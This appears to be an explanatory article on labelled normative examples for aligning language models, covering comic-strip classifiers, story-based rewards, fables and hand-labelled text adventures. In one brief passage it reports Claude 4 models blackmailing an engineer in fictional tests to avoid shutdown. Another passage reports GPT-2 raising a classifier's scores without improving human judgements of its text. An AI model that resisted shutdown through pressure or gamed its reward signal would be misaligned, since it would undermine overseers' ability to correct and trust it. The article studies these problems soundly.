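# Sources of Labelled Normative Examples for Training Value Alignment in Language Models

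## What a labelled normative example is and how training uses it

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the opening of a passage, it computes how likely each possible next token is (a token is a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. Next-token prediction doesn't favour good conduct over bad. The web and books contain kindness, fraud, trolling and murder, and a model trained on them will often produce the bad along with the good, as Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*.

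*Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) defines value alignment as a property of an intelligent agent that can pursue only goals and activities that benefit humans. The aim for a language model is usually more modest. Its answers, and its actions when it has tools such as email, should meet a standard of conduct that its developer has chosen. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides the problem into the technical question of how to build a standard into the system reliably and the normative question of which standard to choose.

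One common tool for the technical part of value alignment is the normative example, a piece of text showing conduct, together with a label that marks the conduct as acceptable or unacceptable. Researchers often pay or recruit people, called annotators, to supply the labels.

### Why examples as well as rules

Developers write rules for their models. Anthropic, for instance, uses *Claude's Constitution* in training, a detailed description of the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models. But Frazier and colleagues note that an open world contains endlessly many bad outcomes, so rules can't cover them all, and a capable system can defeat the purpose of a rulebook without breaking any rule in it.

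Rules also conflict. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, give the example of lying to protect a loved one's feelings, where the norm against lying conflicts with the norm against hurting people close to you. Neither norm specifies which should take priority, but a large set of judged cases does contain that information, at least for the people who judged them. Delphi, the model they trained on such cases, rates killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

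Nobody can write an example for every situation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suspect that where Anthropic's safety training covers too little, the model reverts to the behaviour its original training text made likely. They also found that demonstrations of correct behaviour were often not enough, and that examples worked better when the answers included good reasons. Jiang and colleagues want to use examples to capture the detail of situations and top-down principles to correct prejudices that annotators share.

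### Approval and rightness

A label records that somebody approved or disapproved of something, but it doesn't show whether they were right. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the paper that introduced Delphi, distinguishes "people think abandoning babies is bad", which describes a belief, from "abandoning babies is bad", which tells people how to behave.

Descriptions of what people do cannot, by themselves, establish what people ought to do. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate this with a deliberately bad argument that not telling the truth is ethical because few people tell the truth. One could add the premise that machines ought to have our values, but Kim and colleagues object that most people cheat a little, and that even humans do not want all the values they see in other humans.

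The Delphi researchers held that their model, which was trained on descriptions, remained descriptive, and they released their collection of judgements without endorsing it as correct. But Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that a program that returns a moral verdict on whatever situation a user types in is prescriptive, whatever its makers intended. They also argue that an average of existing opinions cannot replace an ethics, because people work out their ethics through argument and dissent from accepted norms.

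Talat and colleagues were writing about a system that only gives opinions. Their objection applies more strongly when a developer uses labels to change what a model does, because the labels then work as instructions. Whoever chooses whose approval to train on supplies the missing "ought", so Gabriel's normative question about whose conduct and judgement are used, and who is left out, arises again. It therefore helps to read "acceptable" as "acceptable to whoever supplied the label". Peng and colleagues similarly use "non-normative" for behaviour that departs from a group's shared standards, whether or not it is immoral.

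### One situation in six label formats

In a children's comic strip, a boy breaks his father's camera, then admits it and apologises. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues, 2025) reports that its classifier had trouble with this case because it combines a bad act, breaking the camera, with a good one, apologising. The examples below show the case in each of the formats that developers use.

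| Label format | The camera case in that format |
|---|---|
| Yes/no verdict | "A boy breaks his father's camera, tells him and apologises." Label: acceptable. |
| Graded score | The same sentence, with a score of +1 on a scale from −2 (bad) to +2 (good). |
| Rule of thumb | "It is good to own up when you break something that belongs to someone else." |
| Preference pair | A boy asks what to do about the camera he broke. Answer A: tell your father today and say sorry. Answer B: put it back in its case and keep quiet. Record: A is better. |
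| Model answer to imitate | The same question with a single answer: "Tell your father before he finds it. Explain what happened, say you are sorry, and offer to help pay for the repair." |
| Narrated story | "Sam heard the lens crack. Nobody would open that drawer before summer. He carried the camera downstairs anyway, and his father, after a long silence, thanked him for telling the truth." |

Each format loses different information. A yes/no verdict covers both acts, so the annotator must decide which one counts. A score of +1 might mean mild approval of the whole episode, or strong approval of the apology reduced by some disapproval of the camera, and a reader can't tell which from the number alone.

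A rule of thumb names one act and judges it. Both the term and the −2 to +2 scale come from *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), which asked annotators for rules that a reader could understand without the situation, such as "It's rude to run the blender at 5am". One situation can prompt several rules that support different judgments. For example, the paper's rules for punching a friend who stole from you include that injuring a person is unacceptable, that people should not steal, and that wanting revenge is OK.

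A preference pair records only that one answer is better than the other, and both may be poor. A model answer has no separate mark, because its presence in the training set is the label. In the story, the label is the narrator's stance, shown here through the father's thanks. A story can show temptation, motive and consequence, which a verdict leaves out, but it can be misread. If Sam's father had shouted at him, a reader might learn from the same events to use the drawer.

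### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages and can add examples at any of them. The first and by far the largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge, general body of text. The resulting model is fluent but not much use. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows a strong pretrained model continuing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then goes off topic, mentioning the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties.

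Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Lambert lists three methods: fine-tuning on instructions and answers, fine-tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. In reinforcement learning the model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards outputs that earn more.)

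Midtraining comes between pretraining and fine-tuning, and the term has no standard definition. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, use it for a phase that mixes specialised data into general text and is shorter than pretraining but longer than fine-tuning. For example, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained their models on 500 billion tokens in pretraining, 50 billion in midtraining and about 4 billion in fine-tuning on conversations, then on 270,000 preference pairs.

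### Four routes from examples to behaviour

**A classifier that supplies reward.** A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories. Researchers train one on labelled examples until it can label new text, then use its output to reward or punish a language model. Peng and colleagues did this in 2020 with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. GPT-2 wrote a sentence to follow a prompt, and the classifier returned *C* = 1 for normative or 0 for non-normative. Training works by reducing a number called the loss, and here the loss for a sentence was

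loss = *L* + *ρβ*(1 − *C*)*L*

where *L* is the ordinary prediction loss averaged over the sentence's words, *ρ* sets the strength of the penalty and *β* shrinks it a little with each round. An acceptable sentence incurs no penalty. Keeping *L* in the sum stops the text from falling apart into fragments. The method cut non-normative output by 27 to 61 per cent, depending on the dataset. The classifier itself matched human judgements of generated sentences only 81 to 90 per cent of the time, so a fair share of the rewards were wrong.

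**Fine-tuning on good answers.** The developer collects prompts with answers worth copying and continues next-token prediction on them, which makes similar answers more likely. This is the simplest method, and its basic form has no way to use bad examples. Forbes and colleagues fine-tuned models to write rules of thumb for unfamiliar situations, which trains a model to state norms but not necessarily to act on them.

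A **reward model built from preference pairs** scores text, as the classifier does, but it learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt instead of from verdicts on single passages. In Lambert's outline, developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preferences and train the reward model to score preferred answers higher. Finally, they score the language model's answers with the reward model and use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Tice and colleagues used it for their 270,000 pairs.

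**Training on documents.** The examples are written as ordinary documents, and the model trains on them just as it did on text in pretraining. Many are synthetic, meaning another model wrote them. Tice and colleagues' documents included news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction passages in which an AI system faces a choice, acts well and has a reason for rejecting the alternative. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text. On questions offering one aligned and one misaligned action, the share of misaligned choices before post-training fell from 45 to 9 per cent. Adding the documents only during midtraining gave most of the benefit, so a developer can try this on an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

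A label in the wrong format for a route is often convertible, at some cost in labour or information.

| Route | Takes directly | Takes after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that supplies reward | Yes/no verdicts, graded scores | Rules of thumb, by extracting the judgement; stories, once someone marks each passage |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | Model answers | The better half of a preference pair; rules of thumb rewritten as advice |
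| Reward model | Preference pairs | Graded scores, where two answers to one prompt have different scores |
| Training on documents | Narrated stories | Any other format, written up as prose |

### Agreement, and three standards for a source

Before training on labels, a developer will want to know whether a second annotator would have given the same ones. The raw percentage of matches misleads, because two people who label at random will still match fairly often. Kappa corrects for this:

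kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Two annotators who agree on 80 of 100 examples can have very different kappa scores, depending on how often they use each label. If each calls half the examples acceptable, they would match by chance with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. If each calls 90 acceptable and 10 unacceptable, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11. In the second case, their 20 disagreements account for all 20 of their unacceptable labels, so they never agree that an example is unacceptable. Collections of everyday behaviour can easily be skewed towards acceptable examples in this way.

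Al Nahian and colleagues asked people which social value an action upheld or violated. They measured agreement with a version of kappa for more than two annotators and got 0.54, which they called moderate. Much of the disagreement was reasonable, since one action can involve several values, so a low kappa does not prove that annotators were careless. Annotators can also agree because they share a prejudice, which would produce a high kappa.

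The first standard for judging a source of examples is label quality. This depends both on agreement and on whether the label fits the conduct rather than reflecting incidental wording.

Coverage is the extent to which a source includes the situations the model will meet. Kutasov and colleagues report that when Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, the great majority of the data meant to teach good conduct was ordinary chat without tool use. Such data had been enough for chatbots, but in fictional tests where the Claude 4 models could act on their own, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

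Labels can be culturally biased because they record the norms of a particular group. Delphi's 1.7 million judgements came mainly from educated white Americans. Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that their comic-strip labels reflect Western, and specifically American, norms. They add that a model could be retrained on another society's norms if someone found a comparable set of labelled examples.

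## Children's comics and fables, where the author supplies the label

Many authors write children's stories to teach conduct, so they have already decided which characters behave well. If a program can extract these judgements from the text, nobody has to pay annotators to supply them. *Computational Narrative Intelligence* (Riedl, 2016) argues more generally that computers could learn a culture's values from its fiction, where protagonists act them out, since humanity has no user manual to scan in. One of its examples is the tale of George Washington confessing that he chopped down a cherry tree.

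Riedl also saw a difficulty in that authors leave out whatever their readers already know. A newspaper story about a bank robbery covers what was unusual about that robbery and skips what all robberies share. Few stories state their values outright.

### From stories to rewards

In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, Riedl and Harrison (2016) proposed Quixote, a system that turns stories into the numerical reward that steers reinforcement learning. In *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) tried it on a simulated bank robbery with computer-controlled characters.

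1. Crowd workers wrote 60 short accounts of how a bank robbery goes. They used one verb per sentence, no pronouns and two named characters, John the robber and Sally the teller.
2. The program grouped sentences with similar meanings into events, discarded sentences that fitted no group, and worked out the orders in which events can happen. The result is a plot graph, a map of the ways the story can go. The 60 accounts yielded about 350,000 plots, most of them small reorderings of one another.
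3. It matched each event to an action in the simulation by comparing the meanings of the words, and dropped events that had no match.
4. It arranged the remaining plots as a tree, so that it could track how far the story had got. Without the tree, a character could walk in and out of the bank for ever and collect a reward each time.
5. An action that moved the story along the tree earned up to 2 points, depending on how well it matched the event. Every other action cost 1 point.

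When the researchers left out the stories and rewarded John only for escaping with the money, he walked in, opened the till, took the cash and left without dealing with anyone. When they used the stories and matched events to actions by hand, the characters acted out a robbery that followed one of the crowdsourced plots.

Quixote therefore rewards whatever is typical in its stories, including a crime if the stories describe one. Georgia Tech (2016) announced that the system would be rewarded for acting like a story's protagonist, but in this simulation the protagonist is the robber.

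In *Learning from Stories*, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl trained an agent to fetch medicine from a pharmacy. They wrote 213 stories themselves and rewarded the agent more for events that appeared in more of the stories. The trained agent saw a doctor, withdrew money, paid for the medicine and went home. In 74 of 108 comparisons, viewers found it more humanlike than an agent rewarded only for getting home with the medicine.

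However, the agent stole when the researchers deleted just one event from the tree (withdrawing the money, buying the strong drugs or buying the weak ones). Stealing takes fewer steps than buying. The stories contained only acceptable behaviour, so nothing in them marked theft as wrong, and the agent lost 1 point for a theft, as it did for any other step outside the plot.

### Goofus and Gallant

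The American comic strip *Goofus & Gallant* would help with that problem because it has bad examples as well as good ones. It runs in the children's magazine *Highlights* and puts two boys in the same everyday situation, where Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. Frazier and colleagues date its run in the magazine from 1940, and the 2025 paper by Al Nahian and colleagues dates it from 1946. *Highlights* did not exist before 1946, so the strip can't have run there from 1940.

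Frazier and colleagues used only strips from 1995 to 2017, because manners have changed since the early ones. They transcribed the text of each panel, which gave them 1,387 sentences. They then replaced the boys' names with pronouns, since a classifier could otherwise label every sentence correctly from the name alone. A typical result is "He finished his chores before playing." Gallant's actions are all labelled normative and Goofus's non-normative, so no annotator has to judge a sentence. Because the label depends on which boy is acting, the caption about the broken camera has a single label even though it describes two acts.

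They trained several classifiers on half the sentences and tested them on the other half. The best was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that researchers often adapt to classify text. It matched the strip's label 90.8 per cent of the time after fine-tuning, against 61.4 per cent before. A network designed to detect positive and negative sentiment, trained on the same sentences but without BERT's pretraining, reached 75.4 per cent. Much of BERT's success therefore came from what it had already learned about language, while the comic's labels trained it to make this particular distinction.

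### Why a classifier matches the strip better than people do

Twenty people did the same task and matched the strip's own labels, which served as the correct answers, 81.8 per cent of the time. BERT was trained on about 690 of those labels, while the people, as far as the published method shows, had seen none, so the test can't show that the classifier understands manners better than people do.

Precision is the share of sentences called normative that the strip also treats as normative, and recall is the share of the strip's normative sentences that were called normative. The published figures for human participants imply that they rejected 23 per cent of Gallant's acts but accepted only about 10 per cent of Goofus's. Frazier and colleagues had asked them to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context. Going out of one's way to help may well be surprising, which could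 explain why they rejected so many of Gallant's good deeds. The figures also imply that about 62 per cent of the sentences people judged were Gallant's, against 51 per cent in BERT's test, so the two tests don't seem to have been quite the same.

People sometimes disagree with the strip's labels even when they can see the pictures. In *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers whether the conduct in each panel was acceptable, without telling them which boy it showed. They collected 900 annotations and dropped the cases where workers did not agree with the strip's label, which left 772 panels. This makes the training data cleaner, but it also removes the panels on which the strip's editors may have disagreed with other adults.

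Another worry is that the classifier might be responding to tone, counting cheerful captions as good and gloomy ones as bad. The evidence is against the simplest version of this. Al Nahian and colleagues (2025) ran an off-the-shelf sentiment classifier on the captions, and it matched the strip's labels only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for a newly trained BERT.

In the same paper, BERT scored much lower when the researchers trained and tested it on just the 819 captions that had usable pictures. Its accuracy was 71 to 73 per cent, while always answering "Gallant" would have scored about 59. Adding the pictures raised accuracy to 77 per cent. A shortage of examples is not the reason, since this version trained on 655 captions and the 2019 version did far better with about 690. The paper does not explain the gap, and until someone does, the scores above 90 per cent deserve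 some caution.

### Transfer to plot points and science fiction

A classifier that works only on the comic strip it was trained on would be of little use to a developer, so Frazier and colleagues also tested theirs on two unrelated collections. One is *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook for writers that lists thousands of plot situations, such as a man in debt forging a friend's name. The other consists of plot summaries from fan sites for *Star Wars*, *Doctor Who*, *Star Trek* and similar series.

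Neither collection has labels from its author, so five crowd workers labelled each item. The researchers kept a *Plotto* item if at least four workers agreed on its label, and a science-fiction item only if all five did. This cut 900 plot situations to 555 and 800 science-fiction events to 445, leaving only the clearer cases for the classifier.

With no further training (a zero-shot test), BERT scored 74.1 per cent on *Plotto*. This sounds respectable, but its meaning depends on how common each answer is, and the published figures allow us to work that out. Call the share of items in the class that BERT was trying to find *p*. Recall was 0.535, so BERT found 0.535*p* and missed 0.465*p*. Precision was 0.494, so each correct find came with 0.506 / 0.494, or about 1.02, false alarms, making 0.548*p* in all. Misses and false alarms together are all the errors there are, and accuracy of 0.741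 leaves 0.259 for errors:

0.465*p* + 0.548*p* = 0.259, so *p* ≈ 0.256

About 26 per cent of the items were in this class. It is probably the normative one, because *Plotto* builds its situations on conflict. A program that called every item non-normative would then be right 74 per cent of the time, the same as BERT. In every 1,000 items, BERT's answers would break down like this:

| | BERT answers "rarer class" | BERT answers "commoner class" |
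|---|---|---|
| Really in the rarer class (256) | 137 | 119 |
| Really in the commoner class (744) | 140 | 604 |

Accuracy can't distinguish this from giving the same answer every time. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) can. If TP and TN are the correct answers for the two classes, and FP and FN are the false alarms and misses, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

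A perfect classifier has a correlation of 1, and random guessing scores about 0. A program that always gives the same answer also counts as 0, because it never separates the classes. The numbers in the table give 0.338, matching the figure Frazier and colleagues published. BERT without the comic training scored 0.103. The higher correlation is evidence that something transferred from the comic to *Plotto*.

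For science fiction too, accuracy should be compared with that of always giving the more common answer, which would be right for about 63 per cent of items. BERT's zero-shot accuracy was barely better, at 65 per cent, while a similar model called XLNet reached 73 per cent. Frazier and colleagues describe transfer to science fiction as weaker than transfer to *Plotto*, and the best accuracy on science fiction was slightly lower. But the correlations on science fiction, 0.381 for BERT and 0.427 for XLNet, were both higher than BERT's on *Plotto*.

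Scores rose considerably once the researchers trained the comic classifiers further on labels from the new collections. BERT reached 84 per cent on *Plotto*, with a correlation of 0.544, and 87 per cent on science fiction, with a correlation of 0.747. The researchers did not report a model trained on the new labels alone, so this experiment does not show how much the comic contributed to the final scores. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) later gave the zero-shot scores as 83 and 85 per cent, which are much closer to the scores after further training than to the zero-shot scores first reported.

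### Using the classifier to train other models

Peng and colleagues took a step from classifying sentences towards changing what a model does, by using a classifier's output to penalise GPT-2 for non-normative sentences. They report a 27 to 61 per cent reduction in such sentences across three experiments, only two of which involved the comic. The comic classifier transferred badly to ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories about daily life, so they gathered new labels and trained a separate classifier for it. The table shows how often people judged GPT-2's sentences non-normative.

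| Stories GPT-2 imitated | What the classifier had trained on | Before | After | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Plotto* | The comic, then *Plotto* labels | 73% | 53% | 27% |
| Science fiction | The comic, then science-fiction labels | 27% | 18% | 31% |
| ROCStories | New labels only | 58% | 23% | 61% |

The comic therefore contributed nothing to the largest reduction. The *Plotto* result is based on 50 test sentences, so the improvement amounts to about ten sentences. For science fiction, the reduction was 55 per cent by the classifier's count but 31 per cent by people's. GPT-2 had been trained on the classifier's scores, and part of what it learned improved those scores without changing how people judged the text.

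The penalty applied to text describing non-normative behavior, even though writing such text can harm nobody. A novelist would find GPT-2 less useful after it lost the ability to write a sentence in which a villain forges a signature. Peng and colleagues themselves compare their method to teaching a language model to censor itself.

In a 2021 paper, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues used the comic classifier to guide an agent's actions. They built three text-based games in which the agent picks each action from a list and receives a reward for progress on a task. The classifier adds a second signal, which they call a normative prior, meaning a built-in leaning towards conduct that society expects. In one approach, they multiplied the task reward by the classifier's score for the action. In another, called policy shaping, they left the reward unchanged and used the classifier to re-rank the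 available actions at each step.

In the superhero game, the agent must stop a bank robbery. Beating an informant and shooting the robber is quicker than asking questions and talking the robber into surrendering. An agent without the prior learned the violent route. Agents with multiplied rewards took the peaceful route almost every time, and the agent with policy shaping took it more than half the time.

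In the post-office game, a clerk has forms to stamp and loses the credit for one form each time it helps a customer or colleague. Multiplying rewards failed here. The agents hardly helped anybody, because helping earned no task reward and zero multiplied by any score is still zero. The agent with policy shaping helped much more often, but its task score was only about 40 per cent of the best observed.

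The third game, set in a team's changing room before a match, is harder to interpret because the researchers defined a "normative" action as any action that the task does not require and that does not make the task fail. Taken literally, this includes annoying a teammate. For two of the agents, about 40 per cent of counted actions were normative by this definition.

The classifier would not have objected much. These are its average scores for some of the actions in the three games:

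| Action | Score for "normative" | Score for "non-normative" |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 |
| Shoot robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Beat informant | 0.266 | 0.290 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

The classifier labels mocking people as good conduct and walking south as bad. Some of these errors come from how the actions were described. The researchers had crowd workers write three descriptions of each action for the classifier, to avoid biasing the test themselves. With two of the three sets of descriptions, an agent in the superhero game strongly preferred peaceful actions. With the third, the classifier reversed the labels of some actions, and the agent mixed peaceful and violent ones. Captions about children's manners also give a classifier little basis for judging whether walking south is good or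 bad.

In the games, a label from a comic can alter an agent's choices, even when the better choice puts the agent at a disadvantage, but these results don't show that the label is reliable. Because the signal is a single good-or-bad score, anyone can reverse it. The papers on all three projects warn that the same method would train a model to behave badly if the labels were swapped.

### Naming the principle

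A verdict on Gallant's behaviour doesn't explain why the behaviour is right. A classifier that could also identify the reason might handle unfamiliar situations better, and a person could check whether that reason was correct. In a 2022 paper, Al Nahian and colleagues asked crowd workers to describe in their own words the social principle each panel upheld or broke. The researchers then sorted the answers into 13 groups, including humility, patience, cleanliness and politeness.

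A classifier working from text alone chose the right one of 13 groups 32 per cent of the time. People choosing from the same list were right 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for random guessing. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the people saw one panel for each principle, while the classifier saw 155 panels spread unevenly across the principles. Still, the people's low score suggests a problem with the labels. A panel about waiting quietly for a turn, for example, could reasonably go under patience, politeness or respect. When the researchers merged the 13 groups into eight, people's accuracy rose to 24 per cent.

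For the 2025 corpus, Al Nahian and colleagues started from a published list of 54 human values and kept the 27 that suited the strip. They recruited 150 crowd workers to label 400 panels, with three workers labelling each panel, and got the kappa of 0.54 mentioned earlier. Moral Stories, which crowd workers wrote, gives each story its own one-sentence norm rather than choosing from a shared list.

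The researchers used GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, to try to get more consistent labels. Crowd workers first described each picture in plain sentences. The researchers then gave GPT-4o the description, the caption and whether the act had followed or violated a norm, and it chose two principles. They repeated this five times for each case and kept the most frequent answers. People reviewed a sample of 100 cases and accepted at least one of the two principles in 93 per cent of them and both in 61 per cent.

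The 93 per cent is a raw percentage, so it is not comparable with the kappa of 0.54. The crowd workers also had to pick from 27 values with no suggestion, while the reviewers only had to approve or reject two suggested answers, which is easier and may nudge people towards approval. GPT-4o made the labels more uniform but did not necessarily settle which principle a panel is about. BERT, trained on these labels, matched GPT-4o's first choice 53 per cent of the time and one of its two choices 75 per cent of the time.

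The strip's editors still decide whether an act in the corpus is labelled good, but a language model now generates the labels explaining why.

### Fables

A fable's author usually also states the reason, in a moral at the end. The moral is harder to use as a label than the comic's label, although it looks ideal. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) includes Aesop's story of a wolf with a bone stuck in his throat. The wolf promises a reward to any animal that will pull it out. A crane puts her head in his mouth and removes the bone, and the wolf tells her that getting her head back is reward enough. The moral is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked."

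Anyone converting this fable into verdicts would have to supply most of the judgments themselves. The wolf breaks a promise and suffers nothing for it, so a program that used punishment to identify wrongdoing would label his conduct acceptable. The crane relieves an animal in pain, yet the moral implies that she was foolish, or at least naive. The moral is advice drawn from the whole story and doesn't specify which acts are right. Readers in different cultures can also draw different morals from the same tale.

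Marcuzzo and colleagues collected 709 fables and short stories, mostly from the Western tradition, each with the moral that its author or translator gave it. They built the collection to test models rather than train them. A model reads a fable and picks the moral from five options. The wrong options are meant to mislead a model that relies on surface features. For example, one comes from another fable with similar animals, and another fits only the opening of the story.

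Two people checked each fable while the test was being prepared, and 152 of the 709 needed a new moral or a new wrong option. Some of the original morals were dropped because they reflected outdated values, so a fable's label can be clear and still be one that a developer wouldn't want a model to learn.

Larger models did better at picking the moral, but even the best contradicted their own answers in about 20 per cent of cases when the researchers put the question differently, for instance by asking whether a given moral was true or false. Marcuzzo and colleagues suspect that the models match themes in the story to themes in the options instead of reasoning about the moral. If a model can't reliably extract the lesson from a fable, training on that fable may teach it something else.

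Two other collections are less traditional. Guan and colleagues (2022) assembled crowd-sourced stories with morals in two languages, for research on how well models understand and write such stories. Marcuzzo and colleagues point out that many entries are not fables in the classical sense, and that some are Wikipedia excerpts or anecdotes from forums. TF1-EN-3M (2025) contains three million fables that language models wrote to a template, intended for training small, open models. The instructions include the moral, so the label's accuracy depends on how well the model's story illustrates it.

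None of these three collections provides evidence that training on fables changes a model's conduct. A model could recognise morals well enough to score highly on MORABLES, or write a good moral story, without following the advice itself. To test whether the training changes conduct, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the fables, then compare what the two versions do when keeping a promise puts them at a disadvantage.

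## Fiction for entertainment, where the label has to be added

Fables state their morals, and in the comic strip *Goofus and Gallant*, Goofus is always wrong, but most fiction for adults has no such built-in label. Novelists often leave readers to judge a character for themselves, and many are good at making readers like someone who behaves badly. A developer who uses the narrator's attitude or the story's outcome as the label will get many examples wrong.

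In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck decides to help Jim escape from slavery, believes this is a sin and accepts that he will go to hell for it. Twain expects readers to see that Huck is doing right, but a program that copied Huck's verdict would learn the opposite. The narrator of Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita* uses charm and fine prose to excuse his abuse of a child. Outcomes are just as unreliable, since Patricia Highsmith's Tom Ripley murders a friend and ends *The Talented Mr. Ripley* rich and free.

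The judgement may also come very late. In chapter 16 of *Pride and Prejudice*, Wickham tells Elizabeth that Darcy cheated him out of a position in the church. Darcy does not reveal until his letter in chapter 35 that Wickham took money instead, and later tried to elope with Darcy's fifteen-year-old sister. A program reading a page at a time would treat Darcy as the wrongdoer and Wickham as his victim for almost a third of the book.

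Someone has to add the labels, as crowd workers did for *Plotto* and the science-fiction summaries, and decide how much of the story to consider for each label.

### One passage, two sets of labels

Here is an invented example:

> Ines took the keys from her father's coat while he slept. In the morning her brother found the old man turning out his pockets, and lent him his own car. "You're a good boy," their father said. Ines and her brother had both read the letter from the eye clinic.

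The last sentence implies that the father can no longer see well enough to drive, and it reverses both labels.

| Act | Label from its own sentence | Label from the whole story |
|---|---|---|
| Ines takes the keys | Unacceptable: she steals from her father | Acceptable: she keeps him off the road |
| Her brother lends his car | Acceptable: he is generous | Unacceptable: he knows his father can't see to drive |

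The father's praise makes matters worse, because it looks like a narrator's label and goes to the wrong child.

A single label for the whole passage wouldn't solve this, because it would have to cover both Ines's actions and her brother's, just as one verdict on the broken camera had to cover both the damage and the apology. The three best-known labelling projects used games or very short passages rather than novels.

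### Text adventures labelled by hand

In a text adventure, the player reads a description of a scene and types a command such as "open door". In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) labelled actions in 25 text adventures from Infocom, a leading publisher of the 1980s. The annotators, who were graduate students and computer science undergraduates, learned the games' programming language and spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of source code. The code contains the result of every action, so they didn't have to guess it.

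Each label records whether an act is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how much it matters on a scale from 1 to 3. These are some of the examples for acts that affect others:

| Degree | Bad | Good |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Killing a person | Saving a life |
| 2 | Theft, killing an animal | Helping a person altruistically |
| 1 | Lying, trespassing | Feeding a piranha |

An act counts as bad if there is something bad about it, even if other considerations could outweigh that. Philosophers call this a *pro tanto* judgement. Ines's theft would be bad at degree 2 whatever the letter from the clinic said. This rule makes labelling more consistent, but it omits weighing considerations against each other, which is often the hard part of a moral judgement.

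Two annotators independently labelled 42 scenarios from three of the games. They always agreed on the broad category and agreed on the degree 95 per cent of the time. The sample is small, and because the annotators were given the scenarios, the test doesn't show whether a second reader would have picked out the same ones from the code.

The labels also show that the games' own scores would be a poor guide to morality. On the routes expert players took to a full score, 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points were labelled immoral. One game, for example, awards points for killing a lizard gruesomely.

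Hendrycks and colleagues meant their labels only for testing. To steer an agent, they used policy shaping, as Al Nahian and colleagues did in their three games, but with a classifier trained on ETHICS, a separate collection of short scenarios with moral labels. The agent gives each possible action *a* in context *c* a value *Q*, its estimate of the points to come, and the classifier lowers that value if the action looks immoral:

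*Q*′(*c*, *a*) = *Q*(*c*, *a*) − *γ* · 1[*f*(*a*) > *τ*]

Here *f*(*a*) is the classifier's immorality score, *τ* is a cut-off, and 1[…] equals 1 when the score is above the cut-off and 0 otherwise. The researchers set *γ* to 10, which is large enough in practice to ban any action that scores above the cut-off. *Q* depends on the context, but *f* is computed only from the word "I" followed by the command, so "I take keys." would get the same score regardless of whose keys they were or why the player wanted them.

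The agent's average immorality score, which adds up the severity of its bad acts towards others, fell from 3.13 to 1.90. Its progress through the games hardly changed, at 3.64 per cent of the available points compared with 3.68. The paper's text gives the reduction in immorality as 64 per cent, but the correct figure is 39 per cent. The mistake may come from dividing the difference by 1.90 instead of 3.13, which gives about 65 per cent. Two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half of the improvement.

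When the researchers replaced the classifier with their own labels, the score dropped to 0.13. Some of that drop is circular, since the same labels both steered the agent and graded it, but the gap still suggests that the classifier missed a great deal. All these agents earned less than 4 per cent of the points on average, so the results offer little evidence about an agent that can play a whole game.

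### Fan fiction and one narrow question

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked its annotators a much simpler question, whether anyone gets hurt. For *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) took three-sentence openings from a 300-gigabyte archive of fan fiction, stories fans write about existing characters. A language model wrote a fourth sentence for each, and contractors labelled whether that sentence described an injury.

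Even this question needed a careful definition. The sentence had to introduce a new injury to a living person or animal, or reveal that an earlier one was worse than it seemed. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death counted as injuries. The guidance on unusual cases ran to eight pages, according to *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Wounding a vampire counted, for example, but wounding a zombie did not.

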